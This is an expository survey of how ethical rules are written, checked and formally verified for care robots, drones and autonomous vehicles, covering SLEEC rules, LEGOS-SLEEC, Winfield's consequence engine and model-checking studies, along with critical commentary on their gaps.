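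In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) described an intermediate step in which the group chooses a proxy for each principle, something concrete that the robot can check. Respect for autonomy, for example, becomes obtaining the user's assent, which the robot checks with its voice recognition. The group can then write a rule about calling for help that depends on assent. If the robot lacks an ability that a rule requires, the engineers have to add it. If they cannot, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the robot and count this as a good outcome.

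A proxy captures only part of its principle. For example, someone may assent because they are confused or want the robot to stop asking, and the rule treats that assent the same as a considered decision.

### What happens to the obligation in translation

In the three conditionals above, o stands for the entire statement that the robot has an obligation to open the curtains, without the separate operator for obligation used in deontic logic. Troquard and colleagues chose ordinary propositional logic because plenty of software already exists for it, and they argued that rules of this pattern need nothing more elaborate. A solver can derive o from the rule, a request and the fact that the user is dressed, and a planning program can then work out how to open the curtains. They proved that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every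 large set. The set for one household robot should be small enough for this not to matter.

The translation makes o and n unrelated symbols, and it has no equivalent of the axiom in standard deontic logic that rules out opposite obligations. If one rule implies o and another implies n, the solver derives both and finds no contradiction. A set of rules that only assign duties can never be inconsistent, because making every duty true satisfies them all. Designers who want the solver to detect conflicts have to add a formula such as ¬(o ∧ n) for every pair of duties that the robot cannot fulfil together.

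The choice of software also affects what the robot does when it lacks information. Suppose the user asks the robot to open the curtains, but its camera is broken and it cannot detect whether the user is dressed or distressed. In propositional logic, neither o nor n follows. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in the programming language Prolog, which treats whatever it cannot prove as false. The Prolog program therefore treats the user as undressed and calm, so the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells the user that they are undressed, even though they may be fully dressed.

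Another translation turns obligations into statements about events. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, used it in LEGOS-SLEEC, a program that looks for faults in sets of rules. Consider a rule that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed. It becomes:

For every request r, if the user is dressed at the time of r, there is an opening e such that time(r) ≤ time(e) ≤ time(r) + 30.

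This formula is true only if the robot opens the curtains. This is a minor problem while people are still checking the rules, because the program can then restrict itself to behaviour that complies with all of them. But like the formula for the self-driving car that has left its lane, it gives no guidance once the robot has broken the rule.

The word "otherwise" in the rule language is a partial remedy. For example, a hospital robot must examine a patient within 30 minutes, otherwise visit the patient within the following 5 minutes. The visit is a simple contrary-to-duty obligation, but under the language's rules, missing the examination and making the visit counts as full compliance. The verdicts alone would therefore not show that a robot keeps missing examinations.

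"Otherwise" can also follow only a duty to do something, not a prohibition. Designers can write a separate rule for what the robot should do after a forbidden act, but LEGOS-SLEEC may report that rule as a fault. Suppose the rules ensure that the robot never enters an occupied bathroom, and another rule requires it to leave at once if it does. No behaviour that complies with all the rules ever triggers the second one, which the program defines as a conflict, even though designers would want that rule in case the robot makes a mistake.

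### Four kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues defined the faults in terms of the behaviours that a set of rules allows. A behaviour here is a sequence of events, with the time of each event and the conditions that hold at that time.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Triggering a rule makes it impossible to comply with the whole set, either always or in some situation. | After a request, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes and must not open them within 40. |
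| Redundancy | Removing a rule allows no new behaviour. | A request requires an immediate signal, and the signal requires opening the curtains within 20 minutes. A rule to open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing. |
| Insufficiency | The robot can comply with every rule and still do something that people have listed as undesirable. | The robot opens the curtains for a dressed user, who then undresses. No rule requires it to close them. |
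| Excessive restriction | No behaviour that complies with the rules achieves one of the robot's purposes. | After a fall, the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call, but its purpose is to stay for at least 30. |

Designers should resolve conflicts between rules before deleting redundant ones. Suppose one rule requires B whenever A happens and another forbids B whenever A happens. No permitted behaviour then includes A, so a third rule that requires C whenever A happens looks redundant. If the designers delete the third rule and then resolve the conflict, they lose a rule they need. For this reason, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) recommended leaving redundancies until last in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*.

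The same paper deals with conflicts that depend on the meaning of words. For example, when the battery is low, one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning. LEGOS-SLEEC finds no conflict because it treats the action names as arbitrary labels. The researchers asked GPT-4 which actions exclude each other, and it identified this pair. Language models also proposed false relations, so the researchers added a program that removes contradictory suggestions and asked the people who wrote the rules to approve the rest.

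### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues illustrated the process with ALMI, a prototype robot with wheels and an arm that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It can help someone cook pasta and can call for help in an emergency. The following two rules conflict:

- When the smoke detector sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

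Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help. The second rule forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke detector sounds at 12:01, the first rule requires a call by 12:03, and the robot has to break one of the two. If the detector sounds at 12:03 instead, the robot can wait until just after 12:04 and still call in time. The rules therefore conflict only if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. (The article's commentary gives three minutes for this period and also for the ban, which does not match the printed rules.)

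Calinescu and colleagues suggested shortening the ban to one minute. This resolves the conflict, because the robot always has some time left to call after the ban ends. But if the alarm sounds seconds after the fall, the robot still has to wait out the minute, even though the person refused help only for the fall. After that minute, no rule stops the robot from calling against the person's wishes, even if there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have avoided both problems.

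The second rule is also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot is not allowed to call for help. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception so that it applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a way to check for responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and looking for a reaction. But in their description of how to build the rule into the robot, the software blocks the call whenever the person does not assent, unless something of higher priority applies, such as a smoke alarm. A robot built to that description would again leave an unconscious person without help.

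A robot can be badly designed even if its rules have no faults, so engineers also check a model of the robot against the rules. In the article's example, the engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The model checker produces a sequence in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. Three minutes pass before it abandons the ingredients and two more before it calls for help, which exceeds the four-minute limit. The engineers can see from the sequence what they have to change.

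### What LEGOS-SLEEC found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including a drone that looks for tree diseases and ALMI, a robot that helps people get dressed. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for the systems. They reviewed the rules by hand and then ran LEGOS-SLEEC, which took less than a minute for each system.

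The program found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundant rules and 2 cases of excessive restriction. It also reported 44 insufficiencies, of which the writers judged 38 to be real. With those 38, the total is 68 real faults, though the paper's abstract gives 62. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, give 40 for what appear to be the same rules.

The 20 conflicts are the best evidence for the program, since a careful group had just read the rules and missed them. Each conflict depended on a combination of two or three conditions out of more than twenty, which people tend to overlook. The evidence is weaker on how much the program helps ordinary users, because the study had no comparison group and the people who wrote the rules were co-authors, though they had not developed the program.

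More than half of the real faults were insufficiencies, which the program can find only for dangers that someone has listed. If nobody thinks of a user who undresses after the curtains are open, the program will not report that case. It can also miss some conflicts that build up through several rules, so a clean report does not prove that the rules have no conflicts. The writers fixed most faults by adding or refining a rule. Added rules can cause new conflicts, so they would have to run the checks again.

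People also need to understand the reports. Kolyakov and colleagues shortened them and tested the old and new versions with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four were faster with the new version. However, each person used the two versions on different systems, and the doctor resolved the ALMI conflict faster with the old version than the philosopher and the engineer did with the new one. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) instead uses a language model to explain conflicts in everyday language.

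### Nine rules for patients with diabetes

The programs described so far check rules before anyone uses the robot. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built one that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working. Their imagined robot looks after patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, where it guides their exercises and delivers their meals. It follows nine rules:

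| Situation | Default | Exceptions, in order |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is ready to train. | Greet them in their language and start. | They want privacy: also close the door. The room is too warm: ask to keep the door open. Permission was not asked: do nothing. |
| The patient has agreed to an open door. | Greet them and start. | None |
| The room is too warm and the patient refuses an open door. | Close the door and alert the nurse. | None |
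| The patient is not exercising during training. | Show the next exercise after a minute. | They did too few repetitions: encourage them. They have already had encouragement: ask what they want. The exercise has caused physical problems: suspend the session and alert the nurse. |
| The patient is exercising and complains of tiredness. | Encourage them. | They prefer silence: do nothing. |
| Someone asks for the patient's data. | Share the data. | The patient has not consented or the person is not authorised: refuse and explain. |
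| The patient asks for food outside mealtimes. | Explain why they cannot eat now. | Their glucose is low: give an approved snack and inform the nurse. |
| The patient is not ready at mealtime. | Remind them to eat. | They are asleep: wake them gently within 5 minutes, otherwise alert the nurse. They are in REM sleep: let them sleep and inform the nurse. They are at risk of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar): alert the nurse. |
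| The patient is ready to eat. | Deliver the meal. | They want something outside their diet: explain the diet and deliver the meal anyway. Their training results allow it or they are particularly distressed: deliver different approved food. |

One component turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is asleep". An enforcer runs the rules as a formal model to work out which obligations apply, and a third component translates these into tasks that override whatever the robot had planned. Unlike Arkin's military governor, this enforcer can start an action, such as fetching a nurse. The researchers also specified by hand that the robot must never have to open and close a door at the same time, because the model doesn't link opposite duties.

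The researchers tested the enforcer on 750 random combinations of conditions, which replaced real sensor readings. It produced the expected obligations every time. On average, an obligation reached the robot 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of this. The longest delay was 104 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a robot is delivering lunch. With larger artificial sets of up to 60 rules, the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

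The expected obligations came from the same rules, so the test shows that the enforcer follows the rules correctly but not that the rules are good. For example, under the first rule in the table as printed, if the patient wants privacy and the room is too warm, the robot asks for permission only if it has already asked. Otherwise it does nothing, so it never asks for the first time. The word "not" in the last exception must be a slip, but if the formal model contained the same slip, the enforcer would still match the expected results.

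The order of exceptions causes a more serious problem. De Sanctis and colleagues followed the reading by Troquard and colleagues, in which a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold too. A patient might be awake at mealtime, not ready to eat and at risk of hypoglycaemia. The first exception, that the patient is asleep, does not hold, so the last one does not count and the robot only reminds the patient to eat. Under the convention that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception whose condition is true applies, and the robot would alert the nurse. The two conventions give the same results for the curtain rule, but not for this one.

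The training rule works the same way. If a patient finishes all their repetitions and then has physical problems, the robot simply shows them the next exercise. The researchers ordered these exceptions so that the robot would not interrupt patients who only lacked motivation. They wrote that the robot's main program should handle severe problems, which leaves one of the robot's most important duties outside the rules that the enforcer checks.

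Four experts, all computer science researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, reviewed the rules and suggested improvements, including the rule about tired patients. A diabetes nurse might have noticed the missing alert. One rule was also demonstrated on a real humanoid robot, but without its time limits.

### Clothing and distress by degrees

The curtain rule treats being dressed and being highly distressed as either true or false. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) rewrote the rule in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In their example, the user gives each type of clothing a score and sets a threshold of 0.8 for being dressed. A shirt scores 0.4 and trousers score 0.5, so someone wearing both scores 0.9 and counts as dressed. A sock and a hat total only 0.23. A second pair of socks adds nothing, because only the highest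 score of each type counts.

For distress, the program uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It has a rule for each combination, such as one that infers high distress for an old person if the three measurements are all high. Each rule gives a distress value of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). The program then calculates a weighted average:

D\* = (D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

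Here Dᵢ is the value from rule i. The weight wᵢ measures how well the person fits that rule and equals the lowest degree to which any of the rule's conditions holds. When the person is undressed, the robot opens the curtains only if D\* is above 0.6.

Assadi and Inverardi gave an example in which D\* is 0.635 and concluded that the person is highly distressed, because they took high distress to dominate above 0.6. But if only the rules for medium and high distress apply, their formula gives high distress the larger share only above 0.65. At 0.635, medium distress has 55% of the weight and high distress 45%, since 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. The robot would therefore open the curtains for a person whose distress is better described as medium.

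The scores let users decide what counts as being dressed, which may vary with culture and taste. But the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so a threshold of 0.6 replaces the word "highly" as the sharp boundary. Assadi and Inverardi did not test the thresholds with users, and whether heart rate and temperature reveal distress at all is a separate question.

They also replaced "unless" with "if" and "else", which programmers find clearer. Their general scheme turns "when C₀ then A₀, unless C₁, in which case A₁" into "if C₀ then A₀, else if C₁ then A₁". A program reaches "else" only when C₀ is false, so if C₀ is the user's request, the robot opens the curtains whenever the user asks, even if the user is undressed. Their curtain program avoids this mistake because they rearranged its conditions by hand.

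### Autonomy against welfare

The curtain rule passes every check in this section, but it treats autonomy oddly. If a calm adult who is undressed asks the robot to open the curtains, it refuses and explains why. It protects the user's privacy against the user's own wishes, although people can normally give up their privacy. If the same person becomes highly distressed, the robot obeys, even though distress is more often a reason to doubt that someone is deciding freely. A user who notices this pattern also has an incentive to get upset. One could defend the refusal as protecting the neighbours or a user who has forgotten that they are undressed, but in the second case the robot could remind the user and ask whether to open the curtains anyway.

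The diabetes rules put welfare first more openly. A patient who wants food outside the diet gets an explanation and the prescribed meal. De Sanctis and colleagues labelled this exception as reducing autonomy and dignity while preventing harm. The labels identify the loss of autonomy and dignity but do not justify it, and in a hospital a competent adult may usually refuse a diet. The experts sometimes disagreed about the labels. Two thought that refusing to share data without consent protected the patient's autonomy, while a third considered it only a legal requirement, and the researchers sided with the third.

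Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had worked on this conflict years earlier with a robot that reminds patients to take their medication. If a patient refuses, the robot has to decide whether to accept the refusal, remind the patient later or notify someone such as a doctor. It weighs the benefit of the drug, the harm of missing a dose and respect for the patient's autonomy. To get a principle for this decision, the Andersons gave a learning program cases on which ethicists agreed, and the program looked for one that reproduced the ethicists' verdicts.

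The Andersons put their system on NAO, a small humanoid robot. On its web page *EthEl*, Franz Inc., whose programming software they used, calls it the first robot programmed with an ethical principle. In the page's example, two care home residents want to watch different television programmes, and the robot gives the remote control to one because the other watched a favourite show the day before.

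A learned principle can cover cases that nobody wrote a rule for, whereas a SLEEC rule has only the exceptions that people thought of when writing it. But a few verdicts rarely determine a single principle. Suppose ethicists want the robot to accept a patient's refusal of a vitamin pill (harm 0) but notify a doctor about the refusal of a heart drug (harm 2). From these verdicts, the program could learn to notify a doctor when the harm is at least 1, or only when it is at least 2. If a patient refused a painkiller with a harm of 1, the robot would notify a doctor under the first principle but accept the refusal under the second. More cases would narrow the choice, but only where the ethicists agree, and they are most likely to disagree about patients who understand the risk and still refuse.

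## A robot that simulates consequences, and the verification of its choices

A rule about curtains or medication covers only the situations its writers foresaw. A robot could instead predict the result of each possible action and choose the least harmful. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues built software that does this, which they called a consequence engine. It works as an ethical governor with a built-in simulator. Researchers have tested it on real robots and verified a rewritten version by model checking.

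### Simulating every action

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the engine using an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. For each of the robot's four possible actions, the engine simulates the robot and the person together and scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a slow collision scoring 4.

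| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole. |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in. |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in. |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine then chooses an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it chooses an action with the least dangerous outcome for the person. Here that means moving ahead and right, since a score of 4 is better for her than 10.

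Winfield and colleagues noticed that this rule resembles Asimov's law against harming humans or letting them come to harm. Unlike the formula that Bringsjord's group sketched for that law, the rule does not lead to a contradiction when the robot cannot prevent an injury, because the rule only compares the available actions. If the person will fall whatever the robot does, all the actions score 10 for her and the robot protects itself.

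The rule depends only on outcomes, so it allows the robot to hit someone for her own good. The test for double effect would forbid this collision because the harm and the benefit involve the same person, which is also why it forbade vaccinating a child.

The rule as written also has a gap. Suppose the person is standing still on the robot's right, well away from the hole. Moving right would hit her, and the other three actions would leave her unharmed. Because she is not equally safe under all four actions, the second branch applies. It allows any of those three actions, including driving straight into the hole, because it does not take into account the danger to the robot. The robots in the experiments used a more elaborate calculation that did not have this fault.

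### One to save, then two

The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the person. H drove straight ahead and steered around obstacles, but had no information about the hole, a virtual square 60 centimetres wide. A motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds into the future.

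The engine gave each move a score. One part of the score rewarded getting closer to A's goal. A second, stronger part rewarded moving towards another robot, but only when the simulation predicted danger for that robot.

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When the researchers added H, A left its route and intercepted H every time. H's obstacle avoidance then turned H away from the hole, and A continued to its goal. The rescue depended on H's reaction, and a person walking fast might trip over the robot instead.

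The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, so that A had two robots to save. They placed H and H2 at equal distances from the hole. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) gave the results of 33 runs:

| Robots saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

A had enough time to save one of them. In the 14 failures, it set off towards one, turned towards the other, and lost so much time that both reached the hole. It succeeded when small differences in timing and starting position led the engine to detect one danger first.

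The team had deliberately not programmed a rule for choosing between H and H2, partly because Winfield thought ethicists should decide on such a rule. But the 14 failures happened because the controller kept no record of what it had been doing and could change course every half second, not because the moral question was hard. Almost anyone would agree that saving one is better than saving neither, and A could probably have saved one by picking at random and sticking to the choice.

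### The engine as a program that a machine can check

The e-puck trials could not show that the robot always takes the most ethical option. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore used AJPF, a model checker that examines every possible execution of a program written in Java. AJPF checks the program itself instead of a separate model of it, but the researchers first had to rewrite the engine in a form AJPF could check.

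Their version is declarative, which means that programmers list the priorities and the severity of each outcome, and a general procedure does the rest. It first attaches the predicted outcomes to each available action. It then narrows down the actions as follows:

1. For each action, add up the severity of everything predicted to happen to humans. Keep only the actions with the lowest total.
2. Among these, keep only the actions with the lowest total for the robot.
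3. Pass the remaining actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

Falling into the hole is worse than a collision, and protecting humans takes priority over protecting the robot. The outcomes, from worst to least bad, are therefore a human in the hole, a human in a collision, the robot in the hole, and the robot in a collision. The second step also closes the gap in the original rule by ruling out driving into the hole when another action is just as safe for the person.

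Adding up severity scores can lead to bad choices when more than two people are at risk. With the original scores, slow collisions involving three people total 12 and one person's fatal fall scores 10, so the program would let one person die to prevent the three collisions. This could not happen in the case study, which had only two humans.

The researchers tried the program in a simulated world of five by five squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of the two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The researchers then proved a weaker property for each human. For the first, h1, it is:

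□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)))

The symbol □ means "always", and B(r, p) means that robot r believes p, which here means only that the program has stored p as a belief. In words, whenever the robot believes that h1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to h1, it will never believe that h1 has fallen into the hole. (In the printed formula, a misplaced bracket limits the first "always" to the part before the arrow, but the explanation applies it to the whole conditional.)

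A robot that never detected any danger would satisfy this property too, since the condition would never hold. In the small simulated world, the robot's beliefs were correct because the program supplied them.

Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell into the hole, but human 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875. This is compatible with everything AJPF had proved. The robot could not detect that the humans were in danger until they had moved at least once, so it always began by heading for its goal. This took it to the far corner, where the hole blocked its way to human 2. The engine simulates only one robot action at a time, so it could not predict that this first move would make a later rescue impossible.

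These probabilities are a poor guide to how the e-pucks behave. In the model, the robot could reach any square in one step, so the model left out the time lost in changing direction, which caused the 14 failures. The e-pucks also ran a Python program that added up weighted scores, whereas the researchers had checked a different program.

Their most general result came from checking the engine without the simulated world. They gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and let each action have any combination of the four bad outcomes. Each action therefore had 16 possible sets of outcomes, and AJPF checked all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. It proved that if the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ will leave a human in the hole, it predicts the same for the other three actions. It also proved that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative would also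 do so or would harm a human.

This shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly to whatever predictions it receives. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the engine may leave her to fall even though the theorem is still true. The check also could not reveal the problem with three collisions, because no action it covered had more than one collision involving a human.

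### Breaking a lesser rule to avoid something worse

In an emergency, a pilot may break the rules of the air to save lives. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed software that can make similar exceptions, and verified that it chooses "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan" (*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, 2016). An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, explains the method using the example of an uncrewed civilian aircraft.

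The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If none of these plans applies, or they have all failed, it requests new ones from a separate planning program, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. People rank the concerns beforehand, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three options:

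| Plan | Concerns it violates, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), flying below 500 feet (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people | Hitting people (5), flying below 500 feet (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), flying below 500 feet (2) |

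The software compares the most serious violations first. The field with people comes last because it has a rank 5 violation, while the other two plans have nothing above rank 4. Those two are equal at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a rank 3 violation, so the aircraft lands on the road. Landing there breaks the rule about flying below 500 feet, but so would both alternatives.

If the road were blocked, the aircraft would choose the power lines, since 4 is less serious than 5. Adding up the ranks would give the opposite answer, because the power lines total 10 and the field with people only 7. Comparing the worst violations first prevents a list of lesser harms from outweighing a serious one. But it ignores how likely or large a harm is, so a slight risk of bruising one person has the same rank as the near certainty of killing twenty.

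Dennis and colleagues compared their ranks with contrary-to-duty obligations, but the aircraft's concerns are all in force from the start. If the software has to violate one, it can still use the others to choose between the remaining plans, so it does not get stuck as a program using standard deontic logic would. The software does this without an operator for obligation.

The researchers verified the software in a scenario where another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the uncrewed aircraft's turns. AJPF explored every order in which the available plans might succeed or fail. The model had only 54 states, and each property took less than half a minute. One property was:

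□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

Here φ₄ is the most serious concern, a collision with an aircraft. If the chosen plan risks violating φ₄, so does every other plan that the aircraft has not yet tried. The researchers proved similar properties for the three lesser concerns.

These four properties alone do not establish that the software follows the ranking. Suppose turning left has failed, and the software can either return to base, which violates only φ₄, or make an emergency landing, which violates φ₄ and two lesser concerns. It should return to base, but all four properties would still be true if it chose the landing, because returning to base also violates φ₄, which is at least as serious as each concern on the list. According to the paper, further properties of this kind can establish that the software always makes the most ethical choice.

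Even a complete proof does not check whether the ranking of outcomes is right. In a third scenario, the uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on the ground, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a person, or continue straight towards an occupied aircraft. The paper's text lists hitting the occupied aircraft as the worst outcome, and the software turns left. The printed program has the ranks in reverse order, with damage to the uncrewed aircraft as the worst. This is probably a slip in the listing, but a program with those ranks would drive straight at the occupied aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had made the most ethical choice as the paper defines it.

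Asking more people what they value would help to catch such mistakes, but Dennis and Fisher (2024) argued that this does not guarantee that a system is correct, since some dilemmas have no agreed solution. The proof also covers only the plans that the planner proposes and the labels attached to them. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Dennis and Fisher observed that demonstrations of ethical software generally use very simple methods to establish the facts or have someone supply them. If the planner overlooks an empty beach, or labels a busy road as empty, the aircraft can still make the best choice according to its beliefs, even though those beliefs are incomplete or false.

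### What a home robot always or eventually does

Engineers can also verify a robot's behaviour without ranking anything as more or less ethical. Dixon, Webster and colleagues (2014) did this for Care-O-bot in *The fridge door is open*. Care-O-bot is a robot butler in a suburban house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. Sensors detect, for example, whether the fridge is open or someone is sitting on the sofa. Each of the robot's behaviours has conditions for starting it and a priority from 0 to 90. When the conditions for several behaviours hold, the robot carries out the one with the highest priority. A higher-priority behaviour can also interrupt some of the others.

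The researchers translated the robot's 31 default behaviours by hand into a model with 130,593 reachable states. They then checked seven properties in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" (□) and "at some time in the future" (◇). One of them was:

□((fridge_open ∧ ¬user_alerted) → ◇(in_living_room ∧ ◇says_fridge_open))

One property was that whenever the fridge is open and the robot has not alerted the user, the robot will eventually be in the living room and later announce that the fridge is open. The model checker found this false, because the doorbell might ring and answering it has a higher priority. If the robot has already selected the fridge alert, the property is true, because nothing can interrupt that behaviour. Altogether, three properties were true and four were false, as the researchers had expected.

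These results describe what the robot does, not what it ought to do. The fridge property is false even if the robot makes no announcement only because someone has already closed the door, which is not really a fault. A robot can also satisfy every property on the list with a bad set of priorities. The five o'clock medicine reminder has priority 50 and can be interrupted, while the fridge alert has priority 60, so the robot will break off the reminder to report an open fridge. A model checker could confirm this behaviour in seconds, but people have to decide whether it is acceptable.

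As with the car that has left its lane, temporal logic alone cannot express that the robot ought to have finished the reminder. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a more recent approach by Ghosh and Smith that combines temporal and deontic logic. Their model classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and a model checker then examines sequences of actions, such as those of an uncrewed aircraft.

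The results for Care-O-bot also depend on what the model includes. In an earlier model, the researchers assumed that the doorbell never rings and proved several properties of the robot. They could not prove any of those properties in the new model, where the doorbell can ring at any time.

### Connecting the proofs to the robot

Formal proofs are still uncommon in this field. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, found that most work on ethical machines has been evaluated only informally or not at all. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Marie Farrell and three colleagues, describes the state of verification for robots and other autonomous systems more broadly. Dennis, Fisher and Dixon took part in the workshop, and Care-O-bot was one of the 11 case studies.

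The report recommends specifying each part of a system by what it assumes and what it guarantees. In the consequence engine, the decision program guarantees that it will pick the least harmful action, assuming the simulator's predictions are right. The simulator would need to guarantee that its predictions are accurate enough, assuming the tracking system reports everyone's position correctly. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield proved only the first guarantee. Engineers can verify each part with a different method, but according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, nobody has settled how to combine the results into a single argument that the whole system is safe.

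A guarantee can also lapse when its assumptions stop being true. According to the report, changes in a robot's surroundings can invalidate earlier verification. The report lists changing homes and the variety of people in them as open problems for Care-O-bot, and describes social, legal and ethical properties as often difficult to express in existing modelling languages.

In another of the case studies, a robot called BERT 2 hands a person the legs of a table they are assembling together. It should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical trials, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements of the others. Researchers could similarly respond to the 14 runs in which robot A saved nobody by adding travel time to the consequence engine's model and then checking that the robot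 never abandons a rescue it could have completed.

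## Obligations for robots whose behaviour is learned

Anyone can read the consequence engine's list of priorities to see why it chose an action, but a robot that learns its behaviour has no such list. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. This produces a policy, which assigns an action to every state the robot might be in. The policy may be a neural network with millions of numbers, no single one of which represents an obligation such as "keep away from the playground". Engineers can therefore either check the behaviour the policy produces, or impose obligations through a separate component that overrides some of the robot's actions.

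### A safety standard for self-driving cars

Before Shea-Blymyer and Abbas studied learned behaviour, they worked with rules that people had written. Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology division, had proposed a standard called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with rules such as "Do not hit someone from behind". According to the proposal, there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. In their 2020 paper on self-driving cars, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote four of the rules in Horty's logic. They left out two others, including one about being careful where visibility is limited, because they considered them too vague.

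The standard makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. But a driver who brakes repeatedly can make the car behind brake too, so that a third car hits the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read the standard as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from causing such an accident. In the stricter sense of "sees to it", in which an agent cannot see to something already inevitable, refraining from refraining from an action is equivalent to doing it. The standard therefore allows a car to cause a collision between two others.

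The theorem about refraining is not really needed, since any code without an obligation to avoid an outcome permits that outcome. The formula is also narrower than the example, because a car sees to a collision only if its action guarantees one, and the driver of the third car might stop in time. A better rule would forbid making a collision much more likely, but Horty's logic cannot express that because it has no probabilities.

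Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, extended the analysis and ran a model checker on a highway-driving controller. They also added an algorithm for conditional obligations, because the original algorithm could not find the histories in which the condition held.

### Obligation by expected value

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) replaces Horty's dominance with expected value. The care robot discussed earlier can go to a patient's bedside or stay at its dock. If the patient is asleep, going is worth 5 and staying is worth 8. If the patient has fallen, going is worth 6 and staying is worth 0. Under dominance, the robot had no obligation either way. If the chance of a fall is q, going has an expected value of 5 + q and staying has one of 8 − 8q, so the robot ought to go once q exceeds one third. If staying when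 the patient has fallen is worth −1,000 instead of 0, the robot ought to go once q exceeds about 0.3%.

To apply this to learning robots, the logic needs a model of the robot and its surroundings. The usual one is a Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set of states;
- the actions available in each state;
- the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s′) for entering s′.

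The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The quality of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × (R(s′) + γ × the highest Q in s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The number γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. An action is now optimal if no other action in that state has a higher Q. As before, the robot ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. The statement A may itself concern a probability, such as avoiding a playground with a probability of at least 0.75.

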